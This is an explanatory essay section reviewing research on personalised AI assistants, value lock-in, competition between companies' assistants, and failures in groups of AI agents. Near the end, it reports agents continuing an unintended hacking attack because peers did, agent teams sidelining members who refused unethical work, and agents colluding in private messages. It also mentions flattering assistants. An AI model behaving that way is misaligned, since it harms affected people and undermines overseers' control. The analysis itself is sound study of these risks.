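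Some goods depend on people who would not choose one another. In an ordinary town, Ann has neighbours, colleagues and fellow voters she would never have picked, and some of them may change her mind. The members of a chosen world can turn such people away. The members can treat one another as equals, but this doesn't give them equal standing with people outside.

Sharing wealth across society would also be harder. Nozick would let a community redistribute wealth among its own members, but nobody could force it to share with other communities. Rich people could therefore form their own world and keep their money there. Nozick also recognised that some people want everyone united in love or in a common task. His framework lets them unite with anyone willing, but they can't impose their vision on everyone else.

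A world might recover some of this by admitting people through a lottery. Its members would then have neighbours they hadn't picked, and some people might join for that reason. But everyone in the lottery would have chosen to enter it, so Ann still wouldn't meet the people who would hate to live there.

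## What do AI assistants fitted to one user show so far?

Many people already use an AI assistant that adapts to them, though nobody has built a private world. These assistants test part of the reduction, because each one learns from a single user and is meant to serve that user, as Ann's AI would. But all the users still share one world. If Ann's assistant helps her write a complaint about her neighbours, the result affects them too. The assistants therefore provide better evidence about whether an AI can serve one person well than about what would happen if that person lived apart from everyone else.

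### How personal are today's assistants?

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a statement promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. People would direct it towards what they value in their own lives. Zuckerberg contrasted this with directing superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. His proposal resembles the reduction of alignment to a single-agent problem, but he did not explain what would happen when two people's superintelligences pursue incompatible goals.

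Existing assistants do much less. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) note in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that many consumer chatbots remember earlier conversations and profile their users in other ways, such as from browser history.

Companies also limit how far an assistant may adapt. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. Under the revised spec, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that, but only within boundaries that OpenAI sets for everyone. Ann can have a blunt assistant and Ben a gentle one, but neither can change those boundaries.

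Like the base layer's rules, these boundaries must be the same for all users. The company currently sets them, though it could ask the public. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, in which members of the public deliberated about a model's principles. The resulting model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. This seems a fairer way to set the boundaries, but it still requires aggregating many people's views.

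### Users and assistants that learn from each other

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of what would happen to a society's values if everybody had a personal assistant, and ran simulations of it. The model uses no data from real users, so the results can show what follows from its assumptions but not how assistants are affecting people now.

In the model, a user's values are a list of numbers, V. The assistant has its own estimate of them, M. A third list, E, contains the values that would serve the user best in present conditions. E drifts slowly and sometimes jumps, as when a new technology makes old habits useless. At each step the assistant updates its estimate:

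new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate. The user's values change too:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w_learn(E − V) + w_soc(N − V) + random noise

N is the average of the user's neighbours in a social network. The three weights set how strongly the assistant, experience and other people influence the user.

Suppose Ann's concern for privacy is 0.50, her assistant's estimate of it is 0.40, her friends average 0.60, and conditions now favour 0.80. With the default weights, experience raises her concern by 0.015 and her friends raise it by 0.005, but the assistant lowers it by 0.010, cancelling half of the increase. Her concern ends up at 0.51, and the assistant's estimate rises to 0.41.

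Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", a term they admit is unusual. It measures how strongly the assistant's behaviour pulls users back towards its record of their past values. The assistant always carries out tasks according to M, so α doesn't measure how faithfully it does so. When high alignment strength causes harm in the model, the harm therefore comes from the assistant pulling users towards outdated values, not from serving them well.

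Users rely on their assistants more when V and M are close, whether or not either is close to E. This creates what the paper calls a trust trap. Ann and her assistant can agree while both fall behind changes in the world, and because they agree, she has no reason to stop using it. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape, since an assistant that seems to agree with her can hide how outdated its estimate is.

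### How far behind do users fall?

The standard simulation runs 1,000 pairs of users and assistants for 10,000 steps. It includes 60 values, 40 relevant to everyone and 20 relevant only to local groups. The environment drifts by 0.002 per step, α and λ are both 0.1, and w_learn and w_soc are both 0.05.

Tomašev and colleagues also solved a simpler case in which the environment moves steadily in one direction. The user then stays (α + λ)/(λ × w_learn) steps behind it, and the assistant's estimate is a further 1/λ steps behind. With w_learn at its default, the formulas give these lags:

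| Alignment strength α | Learning rate λ | User's lag in steps | Assistant's lag in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 42 |

At the default settings, the assistant doubles the user's lag. With λ at 0.1, the gap between user and assistant is only 10 steps for any α. Under the model's formula for trust, users with a gap that small hand over 99.8% of their tasks, even when they are 120 steps behind. The paper proves that any increase in α makes the total error larger, so no fixed amount of this influence is better than none. But a faster learning rate undoes most of the harm, as the last row shows.

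In another experiment, the environment jumped by 0.8 units, and the researchers counted the steps until average well-being returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer with higher α, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. After a jump of 1.5 units, users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α at 0.5 kept using their assistants throughout and were still badly adapted when the run ended 120 steps later.

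The paper calls this value lock-in, which may be too strong, because another of its theorems implies that users always catch up eventually if the environment stops moving. The delay can still be long. Under the equations with the default learning rates, users at α = 0.5 still have about 37% of the distance to go after 120 steps, compared with 6% at α = 0.1.

The delay could spread to institutions that follow people's values. Suppose institutions close 5% of the gap to average values at each step. Then the social environment changes at half the speed of the outside forces that drive it when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5.

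### Do personal assistants make people more alike?

In this model, fitting assistants to their users doesn't by itself reduce diversity, and people become more alike for other reasons. If the environment doesn't change, each assistant's estimate catches up with its user, and the assistant no longer pulls on the user.

Suppose two groups would do best with values of +1 and −1. With the default weights, contact between the groups leaves them at about +0.33 and −0.33. If the groups never meet, but the company pulls each assistant towards neutral values as strongly as its user does, they end up at +0.5 and −0.5. A company's shared values can therefore reduce diversity that personalisation alone would have preserved. Assistants that learn from one another also converge, even if their users have no contact.

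There is some evidence that assistants influence people as the model assumes. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about the other person, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. In another, short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the second result fits the model badly, because the AI moved people away from their earlier views, while the model's assistants only pull users back toward them.

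The model also assumes that people should adapt their values to every change in their environment. If a society began to abandon human rights, an assistant that kept Ann attached to them would count as a failure. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this. The same problem affects their proposed remedy, an assistant that weakens its pull and learns faster whenever its user falls behind. Such an assistant would need to know which values the new conditions favour and whether people should adopt them.

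### Can competition make companies serve each user?

So far the assistant has been designed to serve its user. But a drug company's assistant might be biased toward recommending that company's drugs. Collina and colleagues asked whether competition between such companies could still lead to good advice for everyone.

In the model, companies first commit to how their assistants will behave. Each user then picks an assistant, talks to it and makes a decision. In the personalised version, a company's assistant can behave differently with each user. In the anonymous version, it must behave the same way with all of them, as it does when anyone can download an AI model and run it.

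The main assumption, called Weak Market Alignment, has two parts. First, a company's total gain from its users must be roughly a sum of separate gains, one from each user's decision. Second, each user's benefit must be roughly a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of what the companies gain from that user.

Suppose Ann needs one of two drugs, one made by Company A and the other by Company B, and doesn't know which. Each company gains 1 if she takes the right drug, plus 0.5 if she takes its own. Neither company is aligned with Ann, but their biases cancel, because together they gain 0.5 whichever drug she takes and another 2 if it's the right one.

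The theorem concerns equilibria, where no company could gain by changing only its own assistant. In every equilibrium with personalised assistants, each user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the companies know. If the assumption holds only roughly, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors.

The drug example shows why. Suppose both companies give Ann poor advice. If either offered her perfect advice, she would switch to it and the companies' combined gain would rise. At least one company must therefore gain from the change and so have a reason to make it.

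This result is encouraging, but it depends on a strong assumption. Companies that care only about selling their own drug don't satisfy it, because their gains don't depend on which drug Ann needs. Companies that all share a bias, such as wanting users to talk to their assistants for as long as possible, don't satisfy it either.

Without personalisation, the guarantee can fail completely. Here is a version of the paper's example with simple numbers. Ann and Ben can each guess a number from 1 to 20 or decline to guess. Two companies know the number. Ann and Ben each get 1 for a right guess, 0 for a wrong guess and 0.1 for declining. The first company gains 1 if Ann guesses correctly and 2 if Ben declines. The second gains 1 if Ben guesses correctly and 2 if Ann declines.

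If each company must tell both users the same thing, both companies stay silent. Each then gains 2, but would gain only 1 by revealing the number. Ann and Ben decline to guess and get 0.1 each. With personalised assistants, the first company tells Ann the number and the second tells Ben, so both users get 1. The companies now gain only 1 each, so they would be better off if neither could personalise.

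Anonymous assistants can also serve everyone well under a stricter condition, namely that each company's gain is roughly a weighted sum of the users' benefits and that the companies can reveal everything they know. But a single new user can undo this, as in the paper's example, where a company gives its only user perfect advice until a second user arrives whom it would rather keep ignorant. The company then stops informing either user, and the first user's benefit drops from 1 to 2/3. With personalised assistants, the original users keep their guarantee no matter who joins.

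Collina and colleagues checked both conditions against survey data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. The weaker condition fitted better as they added models, although very conservative people were consistently harder to match than other political groups. Errors for the stricter condition were about 30–40% larger. This tests the theorem's assumptions but not the theorem itself, since the models weren't competing for these groups.

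Like the model of separate worlds, the proof also assumes that nobody minds what anyone else decides.

### What if the user makes mistakes?

People don't always recognise what they want. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that offers a short list of options to a user who sometimes chooses badly. It finds that an assistant whose preferences differ from the user's can help more than one with the same preferences.

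In one example, Alice is choosing between three routes, and only the best is any use to her. Without help, she picks it 90% of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second-best. An assistant that shares her ranking offers her the top two routes, so she still goes wrong 10% of the time. An assistant that wrongly ranks the worst route second offers her the best and the worst, which she never confuses, so she always chooses correctly.

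Song and colleagues prove that when only one option has any value, the best assistant ranks the user's favourite first and everything else in the reverse of the user's order. More generally, disagreement between the assistant and the user tends to help when it is about options of little value and hurts when it is about the best ones. But a user who chooses almost at random is usually better off with an assistant that shares their ranking, unless the disagreement concerns only the least valuable options.

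The paper therefore warns that "personalizing may end up being harmful" for users who make mistakes. Harmful here means that the user gets less help than another assistant could have given. Under the paper's assumptions, an assistant that shares the user's preferences and is equally accurate still leaves the user better off than choosing alone. The evidence is theoretical, apart from simulations and a dataset of about 5,000 people's sushi rankings, to which the researchers added artificial mistakes.

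This seems to be a good argument against copying a user's ranking, but a weaker one against serving a single user. The helpful assistant still has to identify Alice's favourite route. If it could also identify which routes she confuses, it could leave out the second-best to help her. Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for the wrong box, needs the same kind of help.

The sushi data even give some support to personalisation. A single menu of three kinds of sushi for everybody helped a smaller share of people once their choices became accurate enough, because people who know what they want gain less from a shortlist someone else made.

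### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved groups

Assistants also deal with other AI agents. Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group. Part of this argument is based on experiments with groups, and those experiments use quite different definitions of alignment.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 agents, all using the same language model. At each step they told one agent what the others currently thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. They tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion followed a simple formula:

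½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 when nobody supports it to 1 when everybody does. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. The model's own bias, h, works like an extra lead. When β is 2, a majority against the bias can last a long time if h is below about 0.27, the lead an opinion has with 63% support.

When agents using Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided over how to classify people, they consistently settled on the gender people identify with. When 45 of the 50 agents started out favouring biological sex, nearly every group kept that view. But the same agents ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels from any starting point. With Gemma, a majority opposed to the model's bias could last in more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

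Outsiders could also change a group's opinion permanently. In one test, 35 agents that never changed their minds joined the 50 and later left, and the group kept its new opinion. De Marzo and colleagues write about small numbers of hostile agents, but 35 is a lot to add to a group of 50. They also call an agent aligned when it follows its model's default opinion, but settling on the other side of a contested question isn't obviously a failure.

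Großmann describes a real case in which conformity looks worse. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but carried on. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

Agents can also go wrong by dividing up their work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, advised a client. The researchers based these ten tasks on real cases in which American regulators had punished companies. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits, which the lender Countrywide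 Financial had done through discrimination in the real case. In the other two tasks, teams of programmers built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals, but single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale, partly because they refused the job more often. When some members of a team refused, the others stopped emailing them. With all refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points. Team members worked on narrow parts of the problem and lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. Just adding reviewers didn't close the gap.

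A language model graded the proposals against Anthropic's published principles, and human raters found the same gap when they checked 74 of the proposals. The comparison is convincing because the same model worked both alone and in teams. Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model behaves this way, and newer models might do better.

Private messages between agents are another risk. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared goal and examined both what they said and what they did. According to Großmann's summary, private communication could lead agents to pursue conflicting goals and lower the group's performance even without instructions to collude, but agents that discussed colluding didn't always do it.

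### How much of this would happen in private worlds?

Ann would still make mistakes in a private world, so her AI would still have to decide when to give her what she asks for and when to correct for her errors. The evidence on this decision applies fully there, because it involves only one user and one AI.

Competition protects users because they can compare assistants and switch to a better one, but this protection might not carry over to AI owners. An owner who has forgotten that other AIs exist can't switch, and an AI with no risk of losing its owner has little incentive to serve her well. Owners would need regular chances to try other AIs and some way to remember the results.

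In an extension of the Google DeepMind model that is closer to private worlds, the assistant also filters what its user sees of the environment. At the default settings, a user who sees everything directly is 40 steps behind. The lag rises to 90 steps if the assistant's estimate replaces half of what she learns from, and to 490 if it replaces nine-tenths. As the share approaches 100%, the lag grows without limit.

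In a private world, though, Ann's values might never fall behind her environment, because her AI could keep adjusting it to suit them. Her values, the AI's estimate of them and her environment would then always match, which would get the highest possible score in the model even if she never changed her mind again. Whether that is a success depends on whether she would have wanted to change, which can't be determined from the model. Her old values could also cause trouble whenever she visited somebody else's world or voted on the base layer's rules.

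Separation would prevent some of the group failures. If the AIs never communicate, none can copy another's opinion or collude with it, and owners who never meet can't pull one another towards the average. But all the AIs might share a developer's values, which would make the owners more alike even without contact. The AIs would also communicate whenever they bargained over resources or rules in the base layer, where a false majority or a secret deal could affect every world.

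Some group failures could occur inside a single world. Running Ann's forest, looking after her health and supplying her with companions might take more than one agent, so her AI might be a team of thousands. If that team behaved like the consultancies, each agent could do its own job well while nobody checked whether the whole arrangement was good for Ann.
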